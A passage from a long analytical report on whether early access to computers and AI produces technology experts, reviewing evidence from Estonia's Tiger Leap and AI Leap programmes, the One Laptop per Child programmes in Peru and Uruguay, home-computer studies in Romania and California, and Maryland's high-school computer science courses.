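Estonia had computing experts long before Tiger Leap. The Institute of Cybernetics opened in Tallinn in 1960, and a secondary school in the village of Nõo got a mainframe computer in 1965. In the late 1980s the institute's design office produced a school computer called the Juku, which had a mouse and, according to Estonian World, often broke down. Soviet Estonia therefore had people who could design a computer, some of whom were raising or teaching children. A few Tallinn schools also had classrooms of Western IBM machines in the early 1990s.

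Skype probably did a great deal for the companies that came after it. When eBay bought it in 2005 for about $2.6 billion, its Estonian engineers made enough money to set up an investment firm, Ambient Sound Investments, which backed other start-ups. Former employees knew how to build a product for millions of users, and they had seen colleagues get rich doing it. This would explain why so many founders appeared in the years before Aaviksoo spoke, whether or not they had used a computer at school.

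The state was also a customer of the local software industry. Estonians could file taxes online from 2000, parliament passed a law on digital signatures the same year, and electronic identity cards followed soon after. Local programmers built much of the technology. State demand is only partly a rival explanation to the school programme, because Estonian World argues that Tiger Leap made such reforms possible by getting teachers and pupils used to computers. If so, the programme helped the industry by creating willing users of digital services, most of whom were not experts.

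The last candidate is university funding. In 2009 universities and the technology industry agreed to do for higher education what Tiger Leap had done for schools, and in 2011 the government approved the resulting IT Academy. According to TalTech, Tallinn's university of technology, the scheme almost doubled funding per student on six degree programmes. The universities used the money to hire and keep lecturers, advise students who might drop out and give scholarships to the best students. By 2020, 40 per cent of the funding depended on results, including the number of graduates and the share of foreign graduates who stayed in Estonia.

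The IT Academy came too late to explain Skype or Wise, and it directly reached only 20 to 30 per cent of TalTech's computing students. Even so, its origin raises doubt about Aaviksoo's claim. Education Estonia says a shortage of computing professionals inspired it, when the first Tiger Leap pupils were about 30. The shortage does not prove the school programme failed, since a growing industry can need more people than even a good school system supplies. But when Estonia needed more experts, it paid for better university courses and judged them partly by how many people graduated.

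The uneven rollout offers a possible natural experiment. At the end of 1997, more than half the schools in Tartu County had internet connections, while Tallinn had the fewest connected schools. Researchers could test whether pupils who left school in Tartu in 1998 or 1999 entered computing more often than those in Tallinn, and whether the gap closed once Tallinn caught up. They would also need to compare the two places before 1997, because Tartu has the country's oldest university and its pupils might have entered computing more often anyway. Latvia, which also left the Soviet Union in 1991 and began its own national school computing project in 1997, has produced far fewer large technology companies. This is evidence that school computers alone are not a sufficient explanation, although the two countries differ in many other ways.

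### AI Leap

In February 2025 Estonia announced a successor, AI Leap (*TI-Hüpe*), for about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11, mostly aged 16 to 18. The education minister, Kristina Kallas, argued that the country must prepare its young people well for AI if its economy is to be competitive (Chadwick, 2025, *Estonia announces new AI initiative with OpenAI to roll out chatbots*). Founders of Skype and Wise supported the plan, according to *Estonia* (2025), a notice from Eurydice, the European Union's education network.

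Kallas's argument is about the whole workforce. An economy may well become more productive if its accountants and nurses use AI well, even if the country trains no additional AI researchers. In *Smart use of artificial intelligence requires human intelligence*, a chapter of Estonia's Human Development Report, Lorenz and Kruup (2026) likewise separate everyday users from developers, who need university-level knowledge of subjects such as machine learning, statistics and algorithm design. They want schools to introduce these subjects and pupils to learn to monitor their own thinking before they start using AI.

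In a survey from early 2024, before the programme began, 90 per cent of Estonian upper secondary pupils had already used AI for learning. Ten months later, 47 per cent of teachers said they had never used it in their work. Piret Oppi, who co-wrote the study and now manages part of the programme, reports these figures in *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht. The e-Governance Academy in Tallinn observes that somebody had to bring the technology into schools in the 1990s, but now every pupil has it in a pocket. So AI Leap tries to change how pupils use AI, and in particular to stop them from copying its answers.

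### An app that asks questions

The pupils' app runs on ChatGPT with different instructions. Apolitical, an online network for public servants, gives the example of a pupil who asks for an essay about Greek gods. Ordinary ChatGPT writes the essay, while the app asks what it is for and whether the pupil is short of time. The Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app* reports that if a pupil asks about the chemical properties of metals, the app asks what she already knows, or whether she can think of a metal that reacts with something.

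Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for the app's behaviour, and the developers continuously test it against them. The app should help pupils plan, prompt them to find their own mistakes and ask them to explain their reasoning. It keeps its answers short and replies in Estonian except in language lessons. It checks conversations for warning signs and directs pupils who may need help to Estonian support services. OpenAI is not allowed to train its models on what pupils write.

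Teachers got commercial versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in August 2025, but pupils had to wait. Before the launch, ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* reported that pupils did not want the app and that the law did not allow schools to use it. Parliament changed the law in December 2025, and pupils got access in late January 2026.

The first obstacle has been harder to remove. According to TI-Hüpe (2026), a set of slides by the programme's director, Ivo Visak, the programme had invited 19,674 pupils by May 2026. Of these, 12,417 had opened an account and 5,705 had used the app that month. The slides give monthly use as 45.9 per cent, against a target of 60, but that counts only pupils with accounts. Of all the pupils invited, 29 per cent used the app that month.

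In a spring survey, pupils rated the app 3.07 overall, against a target of 4.2. Only 20 per cent were keen to recommend it, and the slides' figures imply that nearly half would have advised against it. Some pupils complained that it asked too many questions and that ordinary ChatGPT was better. Others liked the questions, and one compared the app to an assistant teacher. Only 182 pupils answered, so the results are a weak guide to what 20,000 think. The complaint about questions is still serious for the programme, because pupils who dislike being questioned can get a finished answer free elsewhere.

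Teachers have changed more than pupils have. By spring 2026, over 90 per cent of teachers surveyed used AI at work. It had led 71 per cent to change the homework they set, but only 31 per cent had changed how they assess pupils.

### What the Estonian study can find out

The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are running a randomised trial of the app. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the number of pupils as nearly 20,000, aged 16 to 18, while Visak's later slides give it as more than 9,000. The researchers combine records of pupils' conversations with standardised tests taken before, during and after they have access to the app. They want to know whether pupils persist with hard problems, plan and check their own work, remember what they covered and stay motivated without prompting. Trials of AI tutors in other countries have measured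 a narrower set of outcomes, mostly test scores over a few weeks or months.

Neither OpenAI nor Apolitical explains what the comparison group uses. Every upper secondary pupil was due to get the app in January 2026, and nearly all could already open ordinary ChatGPT. If the study compares the app with whatever pupils would otherwise do, it will show whether a chatbot that asks questions is better than one that gives answers. That is useful for Estonia, but it does not show what happens to teenagers who have no chatbot, which is what a decision about an age limit would depend on. OpenAI also supplies the product it is helping to evaluate, so it matters that the two universities can publish an unfavourable result.

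The study does not measure expertise in AI, and it would have trouble doing so even if the researchers followed the pupils to the age of 40. Using the invented numbers from earlier, a trial would need about 23,500 pupils in each group to detect even a doubling in the share who become experts. Estonia has fewer pupils than that in the two grades combined.

According to Visak's slides, interim results are due in the 2026/27 school year and findings on the programme's impact in 2027/28. Apolitical had expected findings by the end of 2026. Its account of the programme's first year gave figures for take-up but none for learning.

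AI Leap commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to assess the programme's risks. The assessment, which AI Leap summarises on its website, lists twelve that experts thought possible, including unreliable grades, leaks of pupils' data and a rise in the supplier's prices. Another is that pupils might come to treat the software as a person and withdraw from other people, a worry similar to the one behind American bills on AI companions. The centre began work on January 22, 2026, days before pupils got the app, and finished on June 30. The assessment does not measure how often any of these risks occurs.

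### Younger pupils

AI Leap expanded in September 2026 to vocational schools and to the new tenth grade. The planned expansion was for 38,000 pupils and 3,000 teachers, according to Visak's slides, which also list an offer of tools and training for up to 15,000 teachers in basic schools (grades one to nine). But basic-school pupils still cannot use the app, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026).

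Laura Kalda, the programme's chief operations officer, told a committee of the Irish parliament that the programme was waiting for an impact study before it approached primary pupils, because it did not expect them to have the necessary critical thinking skills yet. Her colleague Armas Riives told the committee that "nobody knows what is the 'wise' use of AI". These remarks, from people whose job is to bring AI into schools, suggest that the programme's managers do not think a delay until 16 would seriously harm Estonia's competitiveness.

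Some supporters of the programme think keeping children away from AI is futile. Markeviciute (2026), in *A technorealistic approach to AI literacy in Estonian schools*, praises Estonia for not "trying to achieve the impossible" by shielding young people from tools they use anyway. Her description fits the upper secondary schools better than the basic schools, where the programme holds the app back. Õpetajate Leht reports that some Estonians find even this too hesitant.

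Estonia's policy for younger pupils limits only what the programme supplies, so a 13-year-old can still use ChatGPT at home. Visak told the newspaper that he and his colleagues know basic-school pupils use AI on a massive scale. The programme gives those pupils no app that holds back the answer, so they mostly use the commercial chatbots that AI Leap was supposed to improve on.

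## Free laptops for children in Peru and Uruguay

Nearly every school in Britain and Estonia got computers, so there is no comparison group of pupils without them. Peru's government created one in 2009 by using a lottery to choose which of several hundred rural primary schools would get a laptop for every pupil. Researchers followed the children for ten years, long enough to see who applied to university. At about the same time, Uruguay gave laptops to all pupils in its public primary and middle schools, and its main university has records of what they later studied. Both governments worked with the same organisation, whose founder thought a trial was unnecessary.

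### The theory behind the laptop

Nicholas Negroponte, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded the nonprofit One Laptop per Child in 2005. He wanted every schoolchild in the developing world to have a cheap, sturdy laptop with an internet connection. The organisation designed the XO and promoted it as a $100 laptop, but governments paid about $200 for each one. Latin America received 82 per cent of the laptops, with about 902,000 going to Peru and 585,000 to Uruguay, according to *Laptops in the Long-Run*, a draft study of Peru by Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2024).

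The theory of learning came largely from Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician who helped create Logo, a programming language for children, in the 1960s. Papert believed that children learn best by making things they care about, and that a computer they can program lets them make a great many things. A child who wants the computer to draw a house has to work out the angles, sees at once when the roof is crooked, and goes back to find the mistake. In this theory, children use the computer as a building material and can learn a great deal from it and from each other, even if their teacher cannot program.

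One Laptop per Child asked governments to follow rules that fitted this theory. Children should start young, between about 6 and 12, and should own the laptops and take them home. Every child in a school should have one, with an internet connection and open software that children could inspect and change. The programme is a better test of the early-exposure argument than word-processing lessons would be, because its designers hoped that children would learn to make things with the technology as well as use it.

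Negroponte was so sure of the benefits that he discouraged pilot projects. When a head of state wanted to start with one, Negroponte replied, "Do you pilot the electricity in your country?" He told this story in Uruguay in 2017, according to *How Uruguay implemented its computer science education program* (Fowler and Vegas, 2021).

### Peru's lottery

The Peruvian lottery covered 956 public primary schools in poor rural districts, all of which taught several grades in one class. The long-run study leaves out 105 schools with a single teacher, because the government decided to give them all laptops. It also leaves out 320 schools from a separate 15-month evaluation, whose control schools got laptops when it ended. The lottery had assigned 296 of the remaining 531 schools to the programme and left out 235. These schools had about 60 pupils each, and the two groups had similar test scores, class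 sizes and electricity supply beforehand.

The laptops held about 200 e-books and 39 applications, including a word processor, a calculator, puzzles, music software, sections of Wikipedia and three programming environments. Almost none of the schools had internet access in 2009, and fewer than one in five had it ten years later. Pupils could not install video games, because they had no connection and the XO did not run Windows software.

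By the end of 2009, the schools in the programme had one laptop per pupil and the control schools had almost none. From 2011, the government sent some laptops to control schools as well, and those schools had 0.25 laptops per pupil by 2013 and about 0.4 by 2019. Comparisons in later years are therefore between pupils who had their own laptops and pupils who shared a few, which would make any effect look smaller. But *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), a summary by Cueto and colleagues of their published study, reports that the findings also hold for the older pupils and the early years, when the difference in access was larger.

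The laptops did not raise test scores. Peru tested second-graders, who are about seven, in mathematics and reading every year until 2016, and the researchers can rule out an average gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Scores did not improve in later years either, when teachers had had more time to learn how to use the laptops. Children from the programme's schools also did no better in fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth grade.

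They were also no more likely to finish primary or secondary school or to go to university. Only the children who were in second grade in 2009 were old enough, at about 17, to enter university by 2019. Of those from control schools, 17 per cent applied on time and 6 per cent enrolled.

The 2024 draft of *Laptops in the long run* reported in its abstract that pupils with laptops were less likely to finish primary and secondary school on time, by 2.2 and 3.1 percentage points respectively. The published article (2025) reports no significant effect on completing either. The estimates hardly changed. The fall in finishing primary school on time, for example, went from 2.2 to 2.1 points. The two versions differ mostly in how much weight the researchers gave the estimates. The published version's more cautious reading is right, because testing a dozen outcomes will probably produce one or two that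 look significant by chance, and neither fall was significant after the draft's own correction for this.

The published article still reports one possible harm. In control schools, 87 per cent of primary pupils moved up a grade each year, and the share was about one percentage point lower in schools with laptops. That difference is only just statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, according to VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), which the researchers wrote themselves.

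### Skill that stayed on the XO

In November 2013 the researchers visited 140 of the schools and tested about 2,100 fifth- and sixth-graders, most of them between 10 and 12. The children in the programme had been in schools full of laptops for about four years. The draft gives the results in standard deviations:

| Test | Advantage of pupils in the programme | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
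| Using the XO laptop | 0.40 | Strong |
| Using an ordinary computer | 0.17 | Borderline |
| Using the internet | 0.08 | No detectable effect |
| Abstract reasoning | 0.05 | No detectable effect |
| Writing down words that begin with a given letter | 0.19 | Borderline, and gone after correction for multiple tests |
| Matching symbols to digits at speed | 0.03 | No detectable effect |

An advantage of 0.40 standard deviations is large for a school programme. It means the average pupil with a laptop could use an XO better than about 66 per cent of pupils in control schools. The same pupil would have scored higher than about 57 per cent of them on an ordinary computer, and barely more than half on the internet test.

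The early-exposure argument depends on skills carrying over from the technology of childhood to whatever experts use twenty years later. In Peru, most of the skill children gained on the XO laptop did not carry over even to a different computer in the same year. The XO ran Linux and had its own interface for children, so pupils who knew it well still had to learn Windows. *Technology and Educational Choices* (Yanguas, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers gave children XO laptops to use at home. Those children got better at using the XO but no better at using Windows or at abstract reasoning.

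The tests do not cover programming, the laptop skill closest to expertise. In the "coding test" mentioned in the draft, pupils match symbols to digits. Some children may have taught themselves to program in one of the three environments, but the tests would not have detected it.

Limited use of the laptops explains part of the result. Only about a fifth of pupils took theirs home, although the programme allowed it. Teachers in the programme reported 4.5 hours of computer use in class a week, compared with 3.7 in control schools, a difference that could be due to chance. Pupils in the programme were 14 percentage points more likely to have used a computer at school in the previous week for entertainment, including games, drawing and music. The increase in use for schoolwork was smaller and not statistically significant.

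So having a laptop led to some use, and use led to skill with that laptop, but this skill did not turn into anything more general. Children from the programme did not reason better, do better at school or reach university more often, and those are the gains that might turn a ten-year-old who is good with an XO into an engineer.

### Uruguay gives laptops to everyone

President Tabaré Vázquez launched Uruguay's programme, Plan Ceibal, in 2007. The first province got its laptops at the end of that year, all public primary schools had them by 2009, and public middle schools had them by 2011. Pupils took the laptops home and could keep them when they finished school. The government also connected schools to the internet, and the share of public primary schools with a working connection rose from 26 per cent in 2006 to 70 per cent in 2009. The laptops came with Scratch, a simple programming language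 in which children snap blocks of code together. Uruguay therefore followed the organisation's rules much more closely than Peru did.

Uruguay's first results were no better than Peru's. In *The Impact of a One Laptop per Child Program on Learning*, De Melo, Machado and Miranda used the exact date each pupil in their sample received a laptop to test whether more days with one meant higher scores. They found no effect on mathematics or reading two years into the programme.

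Plan Ceibal does not seem to have made Uruguayan teenagers unusually good at using computers either. In 2023 Uruguay took part in an international test of digital literacy for eighth-graders (about 13 or 14 years old). *Uruguay en el ICILS 2023* (Oreiro and Viñas, 2024) explains that pupils find information, judge it, and use it to make something like a leaflet, a presentation or a website. Uruguay comes 24th of 31 countries in a ranking by Spain's Ministry of Education, although these pupils started school when every public primary pupil already had a laptop. Most of the countries above Uruguay are richer, and Uruguay might have done worse without Plan Ceibal, so the ranking does not show whether the programme helped. But after sixteen years of free laptops, Uruguay had no lead even in using computers, the skill that laptops can most easily improve.

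### Comparing age groups

Yanguas studied how the children were doing by early adulthood. Uruguay had not assigned the laptops by lottery, so she used the dates of the rollout. Pupils who had left middle school before the laptops reached it did not get one, while pupils a year or two behind them did. In most provinces, the oldest recipients were in ninth grade in 2011, at about 14 or 15. In two small provinces, the oldest recipients were in ninth grade earlier, in 2009 in Treinta y Tres and in 2010 in Florida.

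She then looked at how much schooling people had at about 19. Schooling was already changing from year to year, at different rates in different provinces, so simply comparing older and younger people would have been misleading. In effect, she drew a line for each province through the results of three age groups who were too old for laptops, extended it to the younger groups who got them, and measured how far the younger groups were above or below it.

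In each province, two age groups were partly exposed to the laptops. Pupils in these groups should have left middle school before the laptops arrived, but many Uruguayan pupils repeat grades, so some were still there. Yanguas ran her analysis both with and without these groups.

Her method gives the right answer if results would have stayed on the line without the laptops, but the line is based on only three points. Since 17 of the 19 provinces had the same cutoff, anything else that first affected the same age group would look like an effect of the laptops. Yanguas checked for this by comparing public-school pupils with private-school pupils in Montevideo, who got no laptops. She found similar results, though private-school pupils come from richer families and their outcomes may have been changing differently anyway.

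Her main estimate is that the laptops reduced schooling by about a month, from an average of just over ten years. The margin of error runs from about five months less to about three months more, which suggests there was no large effect in either direction. She also found no clear change in the share of young people who finished secondary school or entered university.

One reason may be that the older age groups caught up. By 2011 the laptops had raised the share of the exposed age groups with a computer at home by about 17 percentage points. By the age of 18 this gap had closed, because families who had missed the programme had bought computers. Uruguay is therefore more relevant than Peru to the question of an age limit, since the people Yanguas compares differ mostly in *when* they got a computer. The average effect is small partly because most children would have had some computer at home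 anyway, although not a personal laptop to take to a connected school.

### What the laptop children studied

Yanguas studied subject choice using records from the Universidad de la República, a free public university that enrols more than 80 per cent of Uruguay's university students. Her sample included about 52,000 new students aged 18 to 20. The changes below are in percentage points, with confidence intervals in brackets.

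| Subject area | Share of exposed students | Change, all age groups | Change without partly exposed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 26% | −3.3 (−5.6 to +2.9) | −4.7 (−7.2 to +2.3) |
| Social sciences and arts | 40% | +3.8 (−4.4 to +7.1) | +5.7 (−3.4 to +9.7) |
| Health | 34% | −0.4 (−5.8 to +3.8) | −1.0 (−6.8 to +4.0) |
| Computing subjects | 4% | −0.6 (−1.8 to +2.3) | −0.7 (−2.0 to +2.7) |

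Yanguas concludes that students who had been in the programme as children were less likely to choose science and technology. If this is right, it is a problem for the early-exposure argument, which predicts the opposite. The finding is still too weak to need an explanation, but there are possible ones. Children who use a laptop mainly for games, music and chatting may come to see it as a household object, or the internet may show them careers they had never heard of.

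Yanguas's table marks the fall as statistically significant only when she leaves out the partly exposed age groups. Leaving them out is reasonable, since they blur the comparison. But even then the confidence interval includes zero and allows for the possibility that the laptops raised enrolment in science and technology by two points. She calculated the intervals by a more demanding method because ordinary tests too often give significant results with only 19 provinces.

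An earlier draft of *Technology and Educational Choices* (Yanguas, 2018) found no significant effect on science and technology, and its estimates suggested a relative increase, the opposite of the 2020 result. The draft's main finding was that the programme had led students towards subjects with good job prospects, especially in health, and away from the arts and agricultural sciences. The draft divided subjects more finely than the 2020 article, which has three broad areas, and this may explain part of the reversal. The 2020 result is weak evidence because the estimated effect changed direction when Yanguas revised her analysis.

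The estimate for computing subjects, mainly computer engineering, electrical engineering and a shorter degree in informatics, is more relevant to AI but even less certain. Yanguas describes the change as a fall of 50 per cent, but a drop of 0.6 percentage points from a share of just under 5 per cent is a fall of about 12 per cent. The confidence interval runs from a fall of more than a third to a rise of nearly a half, so the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish a large benefit from Plan Ceibal from no effect.

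The study gives reason to doubt confident claims by either enthusiasts or sceptics, since it does not show that Uruguay's free laptops greatly increased or reduced the number of students in computing departments.

Fowler and Vegas mention the country's growing number of start-ups and technology firms, but this growth doesn't support the enthusiasts' case. As with Skype in Estonia, the founders grew up before the school programme began. The newspaper article that Fowler and Vegas cite for the growth appeared in February 2013, when the oldest pupils from the first middle schools to get laptops were about 18.

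### Home computers in Romania and California

A home computer may do more than a school laptop, because children can use it for as long as their parents let them. Romania's government inadvertently created a test of this when it offered poor families vouchers worth about €200 towards a computer. It gave the vouchers to the lowest-income applicants first and stopped when the money ran out. Families just below the income cutoff were almost identical to families just above it, so Ofer Malamud and Cristian Pop-Eleches could compare their children. *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital* (2011) describes how the school-age children were doing about two years after the vouchers.

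Children whose families had won a voucher were better with computers but had lower school grades. There were also signs that they did better on a test of abstract reasoning, unlike the children in Peru. The voucher children mostly played games, and few of their families had any educational software. Their grades suffered less where parents had rules about homework.

This result is mixed for the early-exposure argument. Better computer skills and reasoning should help a future programmer, but lower marks in mathematics should not. Malamud and Pop-Eleches did not follow the children into university or work, so nobody knows whether the gains mattered more than the lower marks.

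In *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement among Schoolchildren* (2013), Robert Fairlie and Jonathan Robinson report an experiment in California with 1,123 pupils in grades 6 to 10, aged roughly 11 to 16, who had no computer at home. They randomly chose half of the pupils and gave them computers. By the end of the school year, those pupils were using computers much more than the others, but their grades, test scores and attendance were the same. The experiment covered only a few months, but Fairlie's seven-year experiment with older students at Butte College found no benefit to earnings either.

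Pupils in California, who lived in a rich country and had computers at school, made no measurable gains at school from having a computer of their own, and neither did pupils in Uruguay. These results help answer the objection that schools in the Peruvian trial were too poor for laptops to make a difference. The objection still has some force. In 2016 only 17 per cent of second-graders in rural Peru met the national standard in mathematics, and a child who struggles to read will not get far with 200 e-books. A bright pupil in a good school might do far more with the same laptop.

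Rural poverty also made the Peruvian trial a stronger test in one respect. Only 10 per cent of pupils in control schools had any other computer at home, so the trial compared children who had their own laptop with children who had hardly any access to computers. That is a bigger difference than an age limit on chatbots would make between teenagers who all have phones.

### Teachers and the internet

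Peru gave teachers little help. Each was supposed to get 40 hours of training, but in 2013 only about 63 per cent of teachers in the programme said they had received any, compared with 28 per cent in control schools. The training did not measurably improve their skills with the XO, ordinary computers or the internet. Specialists rarely visited, and when they did, it was mostly to repair the machines. Cueto and colleagues think the lack of teaching support is a large part of why the laptops did so little.

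They are probably right, which is a good reason not to conclude that computers are useless in schools. But their point does not support the programme's theory that children could learn by exploring on their own. It also gives little support to opponents of age limits, since programming and mathematics can be taught well without chatbots. Uruguay moved towards teaching after the laptops were in place, adding robotics from 2010 and lessons in computational thinking from 2017, in which specialists on video worked alongside the class teacher. By 2020 these lessons had reached 2,051 classrooms, but they came too late for nearly all the students in Yanguas's data.

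The missing internet connection is a more serious objection, because later research suggests that internet access raised scores in Peruvian schools. *Dynamic Impacts of School-Based Internet Access on Student Learning* (Leah Lakdawala, Eduardo Nakasone and Kevin Kho, 2023) compared second-graders' scores before and after their schools went online. The gain was 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations after one year and 0.06 to 0.11 after five, enough by then to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd or 54th.

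A new group of pupils took the test each year, so the growing gain cannot have come from children spending more years online. The schools must have got better at using the connection, and Lakdawala and her colleagues found that they gradually hired more teachers with computer training. No lottery decided which schools went online first, so improving schools may also have got connections sooner. Even if the connections caused the whole gain, it was in seven-year-olds' basic skills and came through their teachers, so it is little help in judging whether early contact with a technology produces experts in it.

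In another experiment with primary pupils, this time in Lima, Malamud and several of the researchers behind the rural trial gave children laptops with internet access. According to Yanguas, the children became better at using computers and the internet, but their school results and cognitive skills did not change. Uruguay's laptops also had internet access from the start. The lack of internet access may explain why Peruvian children without it learned nothing about using the internet, but it probably does not explain the other results.

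### Too few children to find the experts

Like the Butte College experiment, these studies could have found no change in the average and still missed a few outstanding experts. The Peruvian trial followed only 3,750 children to university age. At the hypothetical rate of 10 experts per 10,000 children, about four of them would become experts, and the true rate in rural Peru must be far lower. University entry is more common, but the estimated effect on it is still rough. The draft's figures imply an effect between a fall of 2.7 percentage points and a rise of 0.5. A rise of 0.5 points would mean 50 more university students per 10,000 children, several of whom could become experts.

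The laptop programmes therefore make it harder to assume that early access creates experts, though they do not prove that it never does. Anyone who credits a rare expert's skill to her childhood laptop needs some reason to think that it taught her more than how to use that laptop, and the children's results offer very little. A government that wanted more engineers could also have spent the money in other ways. Plan Ceibal cost about $600 per pupil, and Yanguas calculates that the same sum could have paid for full-time teachers in 100 schools.

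Data from Uruguay could give a much better answer within a few years. The oldest middle-school recipients there are now about 32, and public primary schools had roughly 49,000 pupils in each grade when the laptops arrived. Researchers could compare the five age groups just young enough to receive laptops, more than 200,000 people, with a similar number who were just too old. That is enough to detect a rise from 10 experts per 10,000 people to 13, if tax and employment records can identify the experts and researchers can trace those who have left for jobs abroad. They would still have to separate the effect of the laptops from other changes between the older and younger groups, a problem that Peru's lottery solved.

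## Computer science courses in Maryland high schools

In the 2010s, Maryland's high schools added computer science courses for teenagers who mostly had computers or phones already. Peru and Uruguay, by contrast, gave children computers and at first taught them little about computing. The Maryland results are the strongest direct evidence that schooling can enlarge a technical workforce. The students were about 14 to 18 when the courses arrived, and researchers followed them into college and in some cases to age 25.

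### Students who did not expect the course

A 2018 law required every public high school in Maryland to offer at least one "high-quality" computer science course by the 2021–22 school year. About 60 per cent already offered one in 2013, and over 90 per cent did in 2020, according to *Computer Science for All?* (Liu, Conrad and Blazar, 2024). These courses include introductions to the subject, programming in Java or C++, and Advanced Placement (AP) courses, which teach college-level material, but not general courses in computer applications. About 85 per cent of the students who took a high-quality course took only one.

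A 16-year-old who signs up for programming may already want to be a programmer, so comparing her with classmates who did not sign up would mostly measure that existing interest. Liu and colleagues instead used the date when each school first offered a computer science course. If a school started in 2014–15, students who had just graduated could not have taken the course, while those still enrolled unexpectedly could. The researchers left out students who enrolled after the course began, in case some had chosen the school for it. They then compared the change between older and younger students at each school with the change over the same years at schools that did not yet offer a course.

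When a school added a computer science course, the share of its students who took one rose by 6.2 percentage points, and the share who started college as computer science majors rose by 0.63 points. If all the new majors came from students who took a course because their school added it, taking the course raised those students' chance of starting college in the major by about 10 percentage points (0.63 divided by 6.2). The same calculation gives an increase of about 5 points in their chance of finishing a computer science degree within four years. Among students who had no course, only 1.6 per cent started college in the subject and 0.4 per cent finished a degree in it on time.

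These estimates describe students who took a course because their school began to offer one, and they come from an unusual group of schools. Liu and colleagues' course records began in 2012–13, so they had to drop every school that already taught any computing by then. That left 58 of the state's 233 regular high schools, with 50,507 students. Of these students, 52 per cent qualified for free or reduced-price school meals, compared with 34 per cent across the state. The students' mathematics scores at about age 13 were well below average.

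The method depends on two main assumptions. The first is that without the new courses, interest in computer science would have followed the same trend at both sets of schools. Trends were similar before the courses were added, which supports this. The second is that adding a course affected students' degrees only through the course itself. A school that hires a computing teacher may also start a robotics club, or have an ambitious new head who changes many other things, and the method would then overstate the course's effect. Liu and colleagues adjusted for changes in who attended each school, but they could not observe everything else that changed.

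The estimates are also imprecise, because only about 260 students in the sample finished a computer science degree on time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on degrees runs from about 2 to 9 percentage points. When Liu and colleagues allowed each school to have its own trend, the estimate rose to 7.5 points but was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

### What 100 extra students would do

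For every 100 students who take a computer science course because their school added one, about 10 more start college as computer science majors than otherwise would have, and about 5 more finish the degree within four years. Some of the other new majors may graduate later, because many students from these schools who earned a degree took five or six years. Only about 6 in every 100 students take a new course, so getting 100 to take one requires offering it to roughly 1,600.

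Most of the 10 extra majors would probably have studied something technical anyway. Taking a course lowered the chance of starting college in another science, technology or engineering subject by 13 percentage points, more than the rise in computer science. By graduation the pattern was less clear, and some of the extra computer scientists might otherwise have studied social sciences or humanities. The courses did not measurably change how many students went to college or earned a degree of any kind.

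The effects differed between groups of students, though the estimates for small groups are very rough. Asterisks in this table mark effects on degrees and earnings that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Group | Extra course-takers per 100 students | Extra computer science degrees per 100 course-takers | Change in earnings at 24, all students in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
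| Boys | 7.3 | 5.7* | +6% |
| Girls | 5.0 | 4.8 | +10% |
| Lower-income | 5.3 | 7.8* | +14%* |
| Higher-income | 6.4 | 2.3 | −1% |
| Black | 6.2 | 7.1* | +12%* |
| White | 5.8 | 5.6 | +1% |
| Hispanic | 3.9 | 5.3 | −10% |
| Asian | 13.2 | 11.7 | −11% |
| Top quarter in mathematics | 10.5 | 3.8 | +12% |
| Bottom quarter in mathematics | 4.0 | 1.0 | +5% |

Poorer students seem to have gained more from the courses, perhaps because fewer of them had another way into the subject. *How High School Computer Science Courses Affect College Majors and Early-Career Earnings* (2026), a short brief on the study, treats this as a reason to encourage more of them to enrol. The results for the students who were best at mathematics matter more to a country that wants AI researchers. These students were much more likely than weaker mathematicians to take a new course, but its effect on their degrees was small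 and could have been zero. Many of them may already have been heading for a technical career.

### The gain in earnings

Students at schools that added a course were 2.6 percentage points more likely to have a job at 24, and those with jobs earned about 8 per cent more a year. These averages cover everyone whose school added a course while they were there, including the large majority who never took it. Fore (2025) misreads the earnings figure in the Fortune article *One computer science course in high school can boost Gen Z's future*, reporting that students who take a class earn 8 per cent more.

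The correct reading is harder to believe because, in the smaller group of students old enough to have earnings at 24, adding a course led fewer than 3 in every 100 to take one. If those students produced the whole gain, the course would have multiplied their earnings by more than twenty, and nearly all of them would have been out of work without it. Liu and colleagues calculated both effects but consider them too imprecise to rely on.

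Chance or something else at these schools is more likely to have raised earnings. The figures also leave out federal employees, the self-employed and anyone who works outside Maryland, so if fewer young people left the state, employment would appear to rise. If the schools were improving in other ways, those improvements may also explain some of the extra degrees. But a general improvement should have sent more students to college, and it would not obviously have sent them into computer science. The degree result is therefore more convincing than the earnings result.

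### From a degree to a national advantage

A computer science degree is a step towards expertise in AI, but most graduates do other work, such as writing business software. If 1 in 50 went on to build or study AI at a professional level (an invented figure), the 5 extra degrees would produce a tenth of an expert, or one expert per 1,000 extra course-takers. Even that estimate may be too high, because a student who switches from engineering to computer science might have worked on AI anyway.

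The gain for the country could also be smaller than the gain for some Maryland schools if their students take limited university places from applicants in other states, and comparing schools within Maryland would not show this. Thirty American states required all high schools to offer computer science by 2023, up from four in 2017, but other countries were adding courses too.

Even so, the Maryland result is much more encouraging for the early-exposure argument than the laptop trials. It supports a particular kind of exposure, in which a teacher teaches programming to students in their mid-teens. Some of these students got their first chance in their final year of school, at about 17. In their 2026 brief, Liu and colleagues say more evidence is needed on whether starting in primary or middle school would increase participation later.

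Courses in other subjects can have similar effects. *Mathematics Specialization at High School and Undergraduate Degree Choice* (Morando, 2024) found that an English reform that encouraged pupils to study mathematics in their last two years of school led more of them to complete degrees in science and technology.

A shortage of computing teachers may limit how far courses like Maryland's can spread. Most Maryland high schools that offer computer science have only one teacher for it, according to *High school computer science impacts college majors and increases earnings* (2024), an article by the same researchers. Many of these teachers trained in another subject, and people who know computing can often earn more outside teaching.

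### Starting at university

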